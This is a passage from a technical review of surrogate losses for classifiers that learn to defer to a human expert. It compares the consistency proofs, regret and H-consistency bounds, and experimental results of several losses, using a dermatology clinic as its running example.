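At a fixed x, the average of the first term is smallest when the class outputs equal η, and the average of the other two is smallest when â = a. Both parts depend on the class scores, so the proof must show that one set of scores can minimise both. Setting g_k = log η_k gives the right class outputs and fixes T. The deferral score can then be set to log(T · a/(1 − a)), which makes the expert output equal to a. In the example, T = 0.5 and a = 0.6, so a/(1 − a) = 1.5 and the deferral score is log 0.75. All K + 1 outputs are therefore correct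 at the minimum, and because the largest score has the largest output, the system follows the best deferral rule.

Cao and colleagues also prove that this loss allows no unbounded estimate of the expert's accuracy. Any finite scores are the exact minimum for the problem whose true probabilities equal the outputs. An estimator that is correct at every minimum is therefore fixed everywhere, so it can't be changed by patches such as clipping. The augmented softmax lacks this property because a deferral output above one half does not correspond to any real expert. The one-vs-all loss lacks it too, because no real class probabilities match class outputs that sum to 2.19.

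The theorem on symmetric losses does not apply here, although the loss has the same general form, φ(y, g) + 1[m = y]·φ(⊥, g). Liu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Underfitting in Learning to Defer with Consistent Losses*, write out the φ that produces it. Its deferral term simplifies to

φ(⊥, g) = log T − g_⊥.

T contains class scores but never the deferral score, so exchanging deferral with a class changes the loss.

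### The regret bound

Cao and colleagues also prove a regret bound. Both the excess deferral loss and the classifier's own excess error are at most

√(2 × excess surrogate loss).

The classifier's own error is the share of cases it would get wrong if it had to answer all of them, including those it now defers. The deferral loss doesn't count its answers on deferred cases, so a system could follow the best deferral rule even if its classifier were useless on those cases. The bound rules this out when the surrogate loss is near its minimum, which matters if the dermatologist is away. If the surrogate loss is 0.001 above its minimum, the deferral loss and the classifier's own error are each at most 4.5 errors per 100 patients above their own minimums.

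The proof uses Pinsker's inequality, as the calculation for the one-vs-all loss did. Let D_C be the excess loss from the class outputs and D_E the excess from the expert output. If the system picks one class when another is better, its probability of error rises by at most the sum of the absolute errors in the class outputs, which is at most √(2·D_C) by Pinsker's inequality. If the system wrongly chooses between a class and the expert, only one class output matters. Its error is at most half of that sum, because the outputs add up to 1 and any overestimate is balanced by underestimates elsewhere. The probability of error then rises by at most √(D_C + D_E), so the bound for a wrong decision about whether to defer has the smaller constant.

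The published proof of this second case is faulty because it discards three quarters of the expert's term and then uses an inequality that can fail. For example, with two classes, a class output that is off by 0.1 and an expert output that is off by 0.3, the inequality would require 0.065 to be at least 0.08. Keeping the whole term repairs the proof, so the theorem still holds.

The factor of 2 is necessary. The example used for the one-vs-all bound, with true probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 both estimated at 0.5, shows this too if both are class probabilities.

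Another theorem bounds the effect of training on a finite sample, but the bound is too loose to be useful at ordinary sample sizes. Suppose the loss never exceeds 5 and the clinic has 10,000 training cases. At 95 per cent confidence, one of the theorem's two terms alone allows an excess surrogate loss of 0.27. Even if the model class contains the ideal scores, the regret bound then allows up to 74 extra errors per 100 patients.

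### The loss of convexity

Unlike the augmented softmax loss and the logistic one-vs-all loss, the asymmetric softmax loss is not convex in the scores, because the class that T leaves out changes when two class scores cross. Montreuil and colleagues describe the function as "only piecewise smooth" for this reason.

With two classes, leaving out the larger term leaves only the smaller one, so the expert output is σ(g_⊥ − min(g_1, g_2)), where σ is the sigmoid. Take a case in which the true class is the first and the expert is right. Fix the deferral score at 0 and set g_1 = t and g_2 = −t, so that the two class scores tie at t = 0. The lower score is −|t|, and the loss is

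log(1 + exp(−2t)) + log(1 + exp(−|t|)).

The first term is smooth and convex, but the second has a peak at t = 0, where its slope jumps from +½ to −½. The whole loss is 1.787 at t = −0.5, 1.386 at t = 0 and 0.787 at t = 0.5. It is not convex, because the middle value exceeds the average of the outer two, which is 1.287.

If the expert is wrong, the second term becomes log(1 + exp(|t|)), which has a valley at the tie instead of a peak. Averaging over the expert's right and wrong answers at one input leaves a peak if the system underestimates the expert's accuracy, a valley if it overestimates it, and no kink if the estimate is exact.

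With three or more classes, the loss can also curve downwards away from the top-score ties. Suppose the true class and deferral both have a score of 5, the other two classes have scores s and −s, and the expert is wrong. The loss is 4.33 at s = 0 but 3.91 at s = ±1.

Despite this non-convexity, gradient descent would have no false minimum to get stuck in if every input could have its own scores. At a single input, the scores determine the outputs continuously, and the outputs determine the scores continuously up to a constant added to all of them. A local minimum in the scores is therefore also a local minimum in the outputs, and it is global because the expected loss is convex in the outputs.

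The drawbacks appear in models that share parameters between inputs. When the scores are linear functions of the features, a loss that is convex in the scores makes the whole training problem convex. The asymmetric softmax loses this guarantee, which deep networks lack anyway. T also makes the expert output depend on the class scores, so the expert's part of the loss affects how the classes are trained. Montreuil and colleagues show that this effect can grow with the number of experts.

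### The 2023 experiments

Cao and colleagues compared their loss with the augmented softmax, the one-vs-all loss and the symmetric one-vs-all loss in eleven settings, with five runs of each. Six settings used a 28-layer network and CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small images. The simulated expert was right either 75 or 94 per cent of the time on 20, 40 or 60 of the classes. For hate speech and ImageNet-16H, they trained only a linear model on features from an existing network.

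Each table cell gives the system's error, its coverage and the ECE of the expert's estimated accuracy, all as percentages. The augmented softmax estimates are clipped at 1.

| Setting | Augmented softmax | One-vs-all | Asymmetric softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 94% expert, 20 classes | 24.58 / 78 / 4.86 | 25.63 / 90 / 4.35 | 24.54 / 98 / 4.63 |
| CIFAR-100, 94% expert, 40 classes | 21.92 / 58 / 9.22 | 23.23 / 80 / 6.81 | 22.17 / 92 / 6.58 |
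| CIFAR-100, 94% expert, 60 classes | 18.69 / 40 / 11.10 | 19.64 / 70 / 7.34 | 19.30 / 85 / 5.96 |
| CIFAR-100, 75% expert, 20 classes | 25.49 / 86 / 5.07 | 25.94 / 93 / 4.78 | 24.58 / 99 / 4.34 |
| CIFAR-100, 75% expert, 40 classes | 25.13 / 75 / 12.82 | 25.73 / 83 / 5.75 | 24.29 / 97 / 5.58 |
| CIFAR-100, 75% expert, 60 classes | 24.05 / 60 / 18.70 | 22.81 / 80 / 6.10 | 22.48 / 93 / 5.58 |
| CIFAR-10H | 3.82 / 41 / 6.64 | 4.00 / 93 / 0.95 | 3.65 / 94 / 0.94 |
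| Hate speech | 8.65 / 70 / 3.95 | 9.64 / 77 / 1.73 | 8.06 / 82 / 1.53 |
| ImageNet-16H, noise level 80 | 10.63 / 23 / 18.31 | 10.36 / 26 / 8.69 | 7.94 / 37 / 7.39 |
| ImageNet-16H, noise level 95 | 15.08 / 26 / 22.92 | 14.17 / 22 / 11.57 | 12.59 / 39 / 8.13 |
| Chest X-rays | 10.33 / 15 / 6.69 | 10.10 / 19 / 3.98 | 10.06 / 14 / 3.87 |

The asymmetric softmax had a lower error than the one-vs-all loss in every setting, though by only 0.04 percentage points on the chest X-rays. With the 94 per cent expert, the older augmented softmax had a slightly lower error than the asymmetric softmax at 40 and 60 classes, and the symmetric one-vs-all loss had the lowest error at 60 classes, 18.44 per cent. These differences are about the size of the variation between runs.

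The asymmetric softmax had a lower ECE than the one-vs-all loss in ten of the eleven settings, but the gap exceeded one percentage point in only three. The one-vs-all loss did better only with the 94 per cent expert on 20 classes, at 4.35 per cent against 4.63. The largest gap was on the noisier ImageNet-16H images, where the asymmetric softmax had 8.13 per cent and the one-vs-all loss 11.57. The standard errors there were 1.33 and 1.50, so five runs do not establish the size of the gap. The experiments measured calibration for the estimates of the expert's accuracy but not for the class probabilities, although a proper set of class probabilities is the asymmetric softmax's main advantage over the one-vs-all loss.

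### Coverage and deferral budgets

Coverage was highest with the asymmetric softmax in every setting except the chest X-rays. Cao and colleagues take this as a sign of a good system. The deferral loss doesn't reward coverage, but at equal error a system with higher coverage takes up less of the expert's time. High coverage can also mean the expert contributes almost nothing. With the 75 per cent expert on 20 classes, the asymmetric softmax deferred about one case in 90, so deferral could have lowered its error by little more than one percentage point, and its error of 24.58 per cent is essentially that of its classifier.

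The researchers also limited how many cases the expert could take. When a system wanted to defer more than the limit allowed, its classifier had to answer the cases with the lowest estimated expert accuracy. When the expert was 94 per cent accurate on 60 classes and the limit was 10 per cent of cases, the error was 59.44 per cent for the augmented softmax, 31.90 per cent for the one-vs-all loss and 22.91 per cent for the asymmetric softmax.

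Most of this difference comes from how many deferred cases each classifier had to take back. Based on average coverage, this was about 50 of every 100 cases for the augmented softmax, 20 for the one-vs-all loss and 5 for the asymmetric softmax. That works out to about 0.8, 0.6 and 0.7 extra errors per case taken back, respectively, so the asymmetric softmax's classifier was apparently no better on those cases than the one-vs-all classifier. The regret bound guarantees a good classifier on deferred cases only near the minimum of the surrogate, and these networks may have been far from it.

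### Later tests

Other researchers have since tested the asymmetric softmax loss in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (2024), where it was the most accurate of seven methods on synthetic data in which the expert is better on some inputs and the classifier on others. On the tenth of cases that the system ranked highest for deferral, the expert was about 42 percentage points more accurate than the classifier. Over all cases the expert's lead was less than 10 points, so the system had picked out the cases where the expert helped most.

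The results were worse when consulting the expert carried a fee. In 2024 Liu and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100, with an expert who was right 94 per cent of the time on 50 classes. They counted the fee as part of the loss and multiplied the average loss by 100. For the asymmetric softmax, this figure rose from 22.11 at a fee of 0.1 to 35.11 at a fee of 0.4. A modified version designed to prevent underfitting reached 23.42 at the higher fee, so most of the rise came from underfitting and not from the fee itself. At the same fee, the augmented softmax did about as badly (35.32) and the one-vs-all loss did worse (50.65).

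On CIFAR-10, the asymmetric softmax had the highest loss of the three original methods at all four fees, with and without data augmentation. At a fee of 0.1 with data augmentation, its loss was 15.17, against 14.60 for the augmented softmax and 11.33 for the one-vs-all method. The one-vs-all networks had an extra normalisation layer, which may explain part of their lead. All these tests used a single expert. In 2026, Montreuil and colleagues found that the accuracy of the asymmetric softmax fell steeply as they added more experts.

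## Which guarantees hold when the model class is limited?

Consistency describes the minimum of a surrogate loss over all functions. A clinic trains a particular network, or a linear model on fixed features, and changing that model's scores for one photograph also changes its scores for others. The model may therefore be unable to produce the best scores for every photograph, and the surrogate determines which errors it makes to avoid others. Consistency does not limit how bad that tradeoff can be.

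Small models are common in this field, partly because training data that include an expert's answers are expensive, as Mozannar and colleagues point out. Many practitioners also train only the last, linear layer of a pretrained network.

### A clinic where the consistent losses fail

Suppose there are two diagnoses, mole and melanoma, and two groups of photographs. Group A holds 40 per cent of patients, all with moles, and the dermatologist is always wrong about them. Group B holds the other 60 per cent, all with melanomas, and the dermatologist is always right. The model's score for each diagnosis cannot vary between photographs, but its deferral score can differ between the groups. The system can still avoid all errors by answering "mole" in group A and deferring to the dermatologist in group B.

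The augmented softmax loss does not find it. Let p be the probability of "mole" in a softmax over the two class scores alone. In group A, training pushes the deferral output towards zero, which leaves a loss of −log p. In group B the best deferral output is one half, and the loss is 2 log 2 − log(1 − p). The average is

−0.4 log p − 0.6 log(1 − p) + a constant,

which is smallest at p = 0.4. The system therefore answers "melanoma" throughout group A and makes 40 errors per 100 patients. The melanomas shaped the classifier even though the dermatologist handles all of them.

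The one-vs-all loss also gives class outputs of 0.4 and 0.6, because each class has its own yes-or-no problem with a single constant score. The asymmetric softmax gives the same outputs because its class outputs come from ordinary cross-entropy, and the deferral score can bring the expert's part of the loss to zero whatever the class scores are. All three losses are consistent, but each leads to 40 avoidable errors even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation.

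### Realizable consistency

A surrogate is realizable-consistent if minimising it within a model class finds an error-free system whenever the class contains one. The clinic example shows that none of the three losses has this property. Mozannar and colleagues proved in 2023 that the augmented softmax lacks it, and found in experiments that the one-vs-all loss fails too. There appears to be no published result either way for the asymmetric softmax, but the calculation above rules out the property for that loss.

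The multiclass version of the 2018 mixture loss is realizable-consistent, as Mozannar and colleagues note, although it is not consistent. The loss is at least about 0.35 on any example the classifier answers wrongly, and at least 0.5 on any example the system wrongly defers. If an error-free model exists, multiplying all its scores by a growing factor sends the loss to zero, because the gate and the class probabilities become certain and are always right. A model that minimises the loss must then have a loss of zero, so it makes no mistakes. This argument needs a class that is closed under scaling, meaning that multiplying a model's scores by any number gives another model in the class. Linear models and many neural networks qualify. The guarantee covers only problems where zero error is possible, so it does not conflict with the loss's inconsistency on noisy ones.

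Mozannar and colleagues proposed a loss of their own with the same guarantee. With s_y and s_⊥ as the outputs of one softmax over all K + 1 scores, it is

−2 log(s_y(x) + 1[m = y] · s_⊥(x)).

If the dermatologist is wrong, the loss is twice the ordinary cross-entropy. If the dermatologist is right, the model can lower the loss by raising the output for either the true class or deferral, without penalty for neglecting the other. In the clinic, it can answer "mole" with near certainty in group A, defer group B, and bring the loss to zero. The formula is the logarithm-of-the-average mixture loss with s_⊥ as the gate weight, but the decision rule is different. The system defers whenever s_⊥ is above every class output, even if it is below one half.

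The loss with this guarantee is not convex. Take two classes and an expert who is right, and fix the wrong class's score at 0. Scores of 5 for the true class and 0 for deferral give a loss of 0.013. Swapping the two scores gives the same loss. Halfway between, at 2.5 and 2.5, a convex loss would be at most 0.013, but this one is 0.080. Mozannar and colleagues explain that some such drawback is unavoidable, because a convex loss that provably solved the error-free linear case would contradict their proof that this case is computationally hard.

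In their 2023 experiments, gradient descent nevertheless reached zero training error on data that a linear system could handle perfectly. On a test set with 30 features, the new loss and their exact mixed-integer program came close to zero error, while the augmented softmax and one-vs-all losses did not. With noisier data and 1,000 training examples, the lowest possible error was 7.5 per cent. The exact program reached 11.2 per cent, the new loss 17.8 and the augmented softmax 21.4. The same pattern appeared on error-free data in a 2025 test with two experts.

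On real data, the method adds a cross-entropy term for the classifier so that deferred cases still help train it, with the term's weight chosen on validation data. The added term removes the realizable guarantee. With it, the method was competitive with the best alternative on each dataset.

### H-consistency bounds

An H-consistency bound is meant to cover noisy problems as well. For every model h in a class H, it states that

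D(h) − D*(H) + M_D(H) ≤ Γ(S(h) − S*(H) + M_S(H)).

D is the average deferral loss, S is the average surrogate loss, and the star marks the lowest value that any model in H reaches. Γ is an increasing function with Γ(0) = 0, such as Γ(t) = √(2t). The remaining terms, M_D and M_S, are minimizability gaps. A minimizability gap is the lowest average loss of any single model in H, minus the average loss from choosing the best model in H separately for each input. It is zero when H contains all functions.

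In the clinic, the best single model has an average augmented softmax loss of 1.505. With a separate model for each group, the loss would be 0 in group A and 1.386 in group B, or 0.832 on average, so the gap is 0.673. The gap for the deferral loss is zero because one model can handle both groups without error. With Γ(t) = 2√t, which follows from the regret bound for this loss, the bound for a perfectly trained model is 2√0.673 = 1.64, or 164 errors per 100 patients. This bound is true but not useful here, since the system makes 40 errors per 100 patients and could not make more than 100.

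In *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*, Mao (2025) proves H-consistency bounds for a wide family of losses built like the augmented softmax. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* extends such bounds to cases that arrive in a stream while the available experts change.

These results assume that H is symmetric and complete. A class is symmetric if all K + 1 scores come from the same family of functions, chosen independently at each input, and complete if each score can take any real value. Such a class can produce any scores at a single input, though it may not be able to produce the right scores at all inputs at once. The clinic's model meets this condition even though its class scores are constant.

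The condition also makes the bound less impressive than its name suggests. The excess loss plus the gap is the loss measured from the input-by-input optimum, which for such a class is the same as the optimum over all functions. Any regret bound proved one input at a time therefore becomes an H-consistency bound with the same Γ, which is √t for the logistic one-vs-all loss and √(2t) for the asymmetric softmax. The gap adds an explicit term for the harm caused by a limited class, and that term need not be small.

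In ordinary classification, the gap vanishes when an error-free model exists and the class is closed under scaling, so an H-consistency bound implies realizable consistency. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer*, prove this for a family of standard losses and explain that the implication fails for deferral. The augmented softmax is a counterexample, since it has an H-consistency bound but is not realizable consistent. The converse also fails, because the mixture loss is realizable consistent but has no such bound.

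The bounds improve when the best option is always clearly more likely to be right than the next. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) prove this under a condition that makes small gaps rare, assuming that the model class contains a best deferral rule. In the simplest case, the gap is always at least 0.2. For the asymmetric softmax, the square of the extra error probability from a wrong decision is at most twice the excess surrogate loss at that input. Since a wrong decision adds at least 0.2 to the error probability, the extra error probability is at most 2/0.2, or ten times, the excess loss. An excess loss of 0.001 then allows at most 1 extra error per 100 patients, instead of 4.5 without the minimum gap.

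### The 2024 family

Mozannar and colleagues could not determine whether their loss was consistent, and they left open whether any loss could be both consistent and realizable-consistent. The 2024 paper by Mao and colleagues answers both questions with yes. Their starting point is an exact way of rewriting the deferral loss:

c · 1[f(x) ≠ y] + (1 − c) · 1[f(x) ≠ y and f(x) ≠ ⊥],

where c is the cost of deferring on that example. Without a fee, c is 1 if the expert is wrong and 0 otherwise. They then replace each indicator with a decreasing function Ψ of softmax outputs:

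c · Ψ(s_y) + (1 − c) · Ψ(s_y + s_⊥).

This is half of the 2023 loss when Ψ(t) = −log t and there is no fee. The other choices for Ψ(t) are (1 − t^q)/q, with q between 0 and 1, and the linear function 1 − t.

Realizable consistency needs a class that is closed under scaling and a Ψ that is positive at 2/3 and falls to zero at 1. The proof has the same two parts as the one for the mixture loss. The 2/3 arises because a wrong class can be chosen only if its output is at least as large as both s_y and s_⊥, and then s_y + s_⊥ is at most 2/3.

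Mao and colleagues also state H-consistency bounds for symmetric and complete classes. Their theorem for the logarithmic and intermediate versions of the surrogate requires c to be the expert's error, with no added fee for deferring. The linear version allows any cost between 0 and 1. Their proof alters a model at one input and measures how much the surrogate loss falls. It first swaps the scores of the top-scoring class and the most probable class, then moves weight between that class and deferral.

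The linear version has a shorter proof. Its loss simplifies to 1 − s_y − (1 − c)·s_⊥, which without a fee averages to

1 − Σ_k η_k(x) · s_k(x) − a(x) · s_⊥(x).

This loss is one minus a weighted average of the K + 1 options' chances of being right, with the softmax outputs as weights. The system picks the option with the largest output, so even an inferior pick has a weight of at least 1/(K + 1). The excess surrogate loss is therefore at least 1/(K + 1) times the excess deferral loss. An excess surrogate loss of 0.001 allows at most 0.4 extra errors per 100 patients with three classes, and about 10 with 100 classes. The argument works for any expert, including one with extra information, so this version is both consistent and realizable-consistent.

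### Why the logarithmic version is not consistent

The theorem for the logarithmic version does not survive a simple check. Mao and colleagues model the expert as a fixed function of the input. Take the photograph with η = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and a dermatologist who always answers with the first class, "mole". The average loss is

−0.5 log(s_1 + s_⊥) − 0.3 log s_2 − 0.2 log s_3.

The surrogate loss reaches its minimum when s_1 + s_⊥ = 0.5, s_2 = 0.3 and s_3 = 0.2, no matter how the 0.5 is split between s_1 and s_⊥. If both are 0.25, the second class has the largest output. The system then answers "melanoma" and makes 70 errors per 100 patients, whereas answering "mole" or deferring would give 50. The excess surrogate loss is zero, so no bound with Γ(0) = 0 can hold.

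The proof has a gap when the expert's answer is the most probable class. Mao and colleagues treat this case as a repetition of the opposite one, but here the repair requires moving weight towards deferral, and one of the inequalities holds only when weight moves away from deferral.

The failure can also occur when there is only one minimiser. Suppose the dermatologist has extra information and is right 55 per cent of the time whatever the diagnosis. The minimiser then has outputs of (0.379, 0.202, 0.122) for the classes and 0.297 for deferral, so the software answers. It makes 50 errors per 100 patients, whereas the dermatologist would make 45. If the dermatologist is right 60 per cent of the time, the largest class output is 0.345 and the deferral output is 0.370, so the software correctly defers.

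The intermediate versions fail in the same way when the leading classes are close. With q = 0.7, η = (0.40, 0.35, 0.25) and an expert who always predicts the first class, one minimum has outputs of about (0.27, 0.35, 0.11) for the classes and 0.27 for deferral. The system then predicts the second class, which adds 5 errors per 100. The 2023 loss is therefore realizable-consistent but inconsistent, like the older mixture loss. The linear version shows that a loss can be both realizable-consistent and consistent.

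This flaw did not show in the accuracy of the 2024 tests, which had three runs per method. On CIFAR-10H, which pairs small images with human answers, the version with q = 0.7 reached 96.80 per cent, the linear version 96.57 and the augmented softmax 96.27. On hate speech, the q = 0.7 version reached 92.20 per cent and the one-vs-all loss 92.18. These differences are no larger than the variation between runs. Accuracy on real images was also similar in 2025 tests with two experts.

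### Expert accuracy or only decisions?

Neither the logarithmic nor the linear version gives an estimate of the expert's accuracy, a. For example, with two classes, the logarithmic version can output 0.5 for the first class, 0.2 for the second and 0.3 for deferral. These outputs minimise the loss for a clinic where the first class has probability 0.8 and the dermatologist always names it, which makes a = 0.8. They also minimise the loss for a clinic where each class has probability 0.5 and the dermatologist always names the second, which makes a = 0.5. Because the same outputs are optimal for both values of a, no formula can recover a from the outputs alone.

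The linear version moves all its weight to the best option. If the largest class probability is 0.5, the deferral output approaches 1 whether the dermatologist is right 60 or 99 per cent of the time. Montreuil and colleagues likewise point out that the version for several experts can identify a best action but not the probabilities behind it. A clinic that introduces a consultation fee after training therefore has no probability estimate to subtract the fee from and must retrain.

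The one-vs-all loss and the asymmetric softmax estimate expert accuracy, and both fail in the two-group clinic. They fail because estimating class probabilities for every case means fitting the labels of deferred cases too, while a small model may need to ignore those labels to reach zero error.

### Several experts

In 2025 Mao and colleagues extended the family to J experts. If r of them are right on a case, the loss without fees is

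(1 − r) · Ψ(s_y) + Σ_j Ψ(s_y + s_j),

where the sum runs over the r experts who are right and s_j is the output for deferring to expert j. When two or more are right, the first term has a negative weight. With Ψ(t) = −log t, training could then lower the loss without limit by driving the true class's output to zero. The theorem on realizable consistency excludes this choice by requiring Ψ to stay finite at zero, with a limit of 1.

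With Ψ(t) = 1 − t, the loss is one minus the total output of the true class and the experts who are right. This loss is realizable-consistent, and for symmetric and complete hypothesis classes it has an H-consistency bound with a factor of K + J.

To test the realizable guarantee, Mao and colleagues generated data from a mixture of Gaussians on which a linear system with two experts could make no errors. Versions with q = 0.7 and q = 1 approached 100 per cent accuracy as the training set grew. Multi-expert versions of the one-vs-all and augmented softmax losses never came near an error-free system. Each expert was right only where the error-free system chose that expert, so the two were never right on the same case. The experiment supports the guarantee but doesn't test cases where both experts are right, which is where the negative weight matters.

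On real images, the linear version was only slightly more accurate than the one-vs-all system and deferred to the experts more often. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, it reached 96.08 per cent accuracy and answered 27 per cent of cases itself, while the one-vs-all system reached 95.91 per cent and answered 65 per cent. Mao and colleagues do not claim an advantage on data like these, where no model is error-free.

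Another approach trains the classifier first, freezes it, and then learns only the deferral rule. Mao proves realizable consistency for such two-stage losses when the cost of deferring is constant. The 2025 paper extends this to costs based on experts' errors. With one human expert, the extension needs no further assumption about who is right, but with more, it requires that at most one of the experts, counting the frozen classifier, is right on each case. The guarantee applies only if some deferral rule makes no errors with the frozen classifier. In the two-group clinic, ordinary training would produce a classifier that always answers "melanoma". Both it and the dermatologist are then wrong in group A, so no deferral rule can avoid errors there.

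The table covers losses for a single expert without a fee. "Calculation" marks a result that comes from a short derivation rather than a published theorem. Entries in the H-consistency column are for symmetric and complete model classes, and those in the realizable column are for classes closed under scaling. The last column shows whether the outputs that minimize the loss yield the expert's accuracy through an estimate that is always between 0 and 1.

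| Loss | Convex in the scores | Consistent | Regret bound | H-consistency bound | Realizable-consistent | Bounded expert accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiclass mixture | Disproved: Mozannar and colleagues | Disproved: Mozannar and Sontag | Disproved: follows from inconsistency | Disproved: Mao and colleagues, 2024 | Proved: Mozannar and colleagues | Disproved: calculation |
| Augmented softmax | Proved: Mozannar and Sontag | Proved: Mozannar and Sontag | Proved: Charusaie and colleagues | Proved: Mao | Disproved: Mozannar and colleagues | Disproved: Verma and Nalisnick |
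| One-vs-all, logistic | Proved: calculation | Proved: Verma and Nalisnick | Proved: calculation | Proved: calculation | Disproved: calculation | Proved: Verma and Nalisnick |
| Asymmetric softmax | Disproved: calculation | Proved: Cao and colleagues | Proved: Cao and colleagues | Proved: calculation | Disproved: calculation | Proved: Cao and colleagues |
| 2023 loss, Ψ(t) = −log t | Disproved: Mozannar and colleagues | Disproved: calculation, against the 2024 theorem | Disproved: calculation | Disproved: calculation | Proved: Mozannar and colleagues | Disproved: calculation |
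| 2024 linear version, Ψ(t) = 1 − t | Disproved: calculation | Proved: Mao and colleagues, 2024 | Proved: Mao and colleagues, 2024 | Proved: Mao and colleagues, 2024 | Proved: Mao and colleagues, 2024 | Disproved: Montreuil and colleagues |

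## Why can a consistent loss still train a poor deferral rule?

A network may be large enough to represent the best deferral rule and still fail to learn it from a limited number of examples and gradient steps. Researchers have found that the standard consistent losses underfit when there is a fee for consulting the expert or when there are many experts. The trained classifier then makes many mistakes even on its own training data.

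### What a fee does to the training targets

Suppose a clinic distinguishes 100 diagnoses and charges a fee of 0.1 per consultation, and the dermatologist gets a particular lesion wrong. The augmented softmax loss weights each option by the highest cost minus that option's cost. Deferring has the highest cost here, 1.1, so the true diagnosis gets a weight of 1.1, each of the 99 wrong diagnoses gets 0.1 and deferral gets 0. The weights add up to 11, so the true diagnosis has a training target of only 10 per cent, compared with 100 per cent if there were no fee.

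The loss remains consistent because the true diagnosis still has the largest target. But the fee spreads 10 of the 11 units of weight evenly over all 100 diagnoses, and only the remaining unit depends on the label. This problem grows with the number of classes. With three diagnoses, the same fee would leave the true one with 85 per cent of the weight.

Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues identified this effect in *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2022). They compare it to label smoothing, a training technique that deliberately moves a little of the target from the true class to the others. In their test on CIFAR-100, an 8-layer network could defer to a 32-layer one. As they raised the fee for deferring from 0 towards 1, the small network's training accuracy fell markedly and its outputs became more even. The fall points to underfitting, because an overfitted network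 would have done well on the training images. Their version of the loss smooths the targets on every example, but they acknowledge that the original 2020 loss does so only where the expert is wrong.

They also extended the one-vs-all loss to include a fee c. When this loss is minimized, the output for class k is (η_k + c)/(1 + c). With c = 0.1, when the diagnosis is certain, the correct class has a target of 1 and each wrong class has a target of about 0.09, however many classes there are. The gap stays wide, yet Narasimhan and colleagues found similar underfitting, so a narrow gap cannot be the whole explanation.

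### Adding the fee after training

Narasimhan and colleagues propose two remedies, both of which train the classifier as if deferring carried no fee. The simpler one learns the class probabilities with ordinary cross-entropy and the expert's accuracy with a separate yes-or-no problem. The separate-heads loss later extended this combination to several experts. The system subtracts the fee from the estimated expert accuracy â(x) only when comparing it with the class probabilities, so the clinic can change the fee without retraining.

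But errors in the estimates still affect the decisions. A theorem in the same paper bounds the excess deferral loss by (1 + c) times the average total error in the class probabilities plus twice the average error in the expert accuracy.

The other remedy freezes the trained classifier and learns a new deferral score r(x) by minimising

1[classifier wrong] · log(1 + exp(−r(x))) + (1[m ≠ y] + c) · log(1 + exp(r(x))).

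The system defers when r(x) is positive. If e(x) is the classifier's error rate at x, the best score satisfies

σ(r(x)) = e(x) / (e(x) + 1 − a(x) + c),

which exceeds one half exactly when the classifier's error rate is higher than the expert's error rate plus the fee. For the photograph with η = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and a = 0.6, a fee of 0.15 gives 0.5/1.05 = 0.48, so the software answers. This method doesn't require good probability estimates, but the clinic has to retrain r(x) whenever the fee changes.

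In the 2022 tests on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the experts were networks trained on only some of the classes, such as the dog breeds in ImageNet. Both remedies beat the augmented softmax and one-vs-all losses at most deferral rates, especially when the fee was high and the systems deferred few cases. At high fees, the two older losses did significantly worse than an ordinary classifier that never deferred. On these images, adding the fee to the comparison worked slightly better than retraining the deferral score. Retraining worked better on synthetic data with a linear model, which could not estimate the class probabilities well.

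### Changing the loss itself

In 2024, Liu and colleagues found a way to keep the fee in the training loss without smoothing over every class. The fee matters only in the comparison between deferral and the best class, so the other classes don't need the extra weight. Let φ(i, g) again be a multiclass loss with i as the correct option. Their loss is

φ(y, g) + c · 1[m ≠ y] · min_k φ(k, g) + (1 − c) · 1[m = y] · φ(⊥, g).

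This loss takes a minimum over the K classes where the older losses take a sum. For the losses considered here, the minimum selects the class that the network currently scores highest. In the clinic with 100 diagnoses, the target for the true diagnosis is now 100 per cent if the network already ranks it first, and 91 per cent if not.

Liu and colleagues prove that this loss is consistent when φ comes from the augmented softmax, one-vs-all or asymmetric softmax loss, because the extra weight lowers the expected loss most when it falls on the most probable class. They also prove that, where the expert's accuracy is limited, the classifier's excess error is at most a constant times the excess surrogate loss itself, rather than its square root. For the augmented softmax with a fee of 0.1 and an expert who is always wrong, the constant is 1/log 1.1, or about 10.5, so an excess loss of 0.001 allows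 at most about 1 extra error per 100 patients. However, the minimum in this loss makes even the augmented softmax version non-convex, because it adds a ridge wherever the two highest class scores tie.

The table compares the modified losses with the originals on CIFAR-100, using the expert who was right 94 per cent of the time on 50 classes. The figures are again average deferral losses, including fees, multiplied by 100.

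| Loss | Fee 0.1, original | Fee 0.1, modified | Fee 0.4, original | Fee 0.4, modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augmented softmax | 22.18 | 20.56 | 35.32 | 24.41 |
| One-vs-all | 24.69 | 22.86 | 50.65 | 25.20 |
| Asymmetric softmax | 22.11 | 21.71 | 35.11 | 23.42 |

The gains were smaller on CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes. The loss for the augmented softmax fell from 19.24 to 15.20 at a fee of 0.4 with data augmentation.

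On CIFAR-100 at the same fee, the modified asymmetric softmax answered 97.8 per cent of cases itself, so most of its gain must have come from recovering a competent classifier rather than from choosing better cases to defer. Liu and colleagues did not compare their loss with the 2022 remedies because, they said, those require retraining. The new deferral score does require retraining, but adding the fee to the final comparison does not, so it remains unclear whether changing the loss is better than leaving the fee out of training.

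### More experts, worse classifiers

With several experts, the augmented softmax loss adds a term for every expert who is right, which divides every target by 1 + A, where A is the sum of the experts' accuracies. Suppose the clinic employs 24 dermatologists who always agree with one another, each with an accuracy of 0.6 on the usual photograph. Twenty-three of them add no information, so the best decision is the same as with one. But A rises from 0.6 to 14.4, so the target for the most probable diagnosis falls from 0.5/1.6 = 0.31 to 0.5/15.4 = 0.03.

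In 2026, Liu and colleagues argued that such flat targets cause underfitting even when there is no penalty for consulting the experts (c = 0). The 2024 remedy does not help in that case because it is identical to the original loss.

In an ImageNet experiment, each simulated expert was right 88 per cent of the time on five dog breeds of its own and 75 per cent on other breeds, and guessed on everything else. Going from 4 experts to 20 raised the error of the augmented softmax system from 42.74 to 48.00 per cent and that of the one-vs-all system from 45.77 to 66.56 per cent, even though every new expert added a speciality and the lowest achievable error could therefore only fall.

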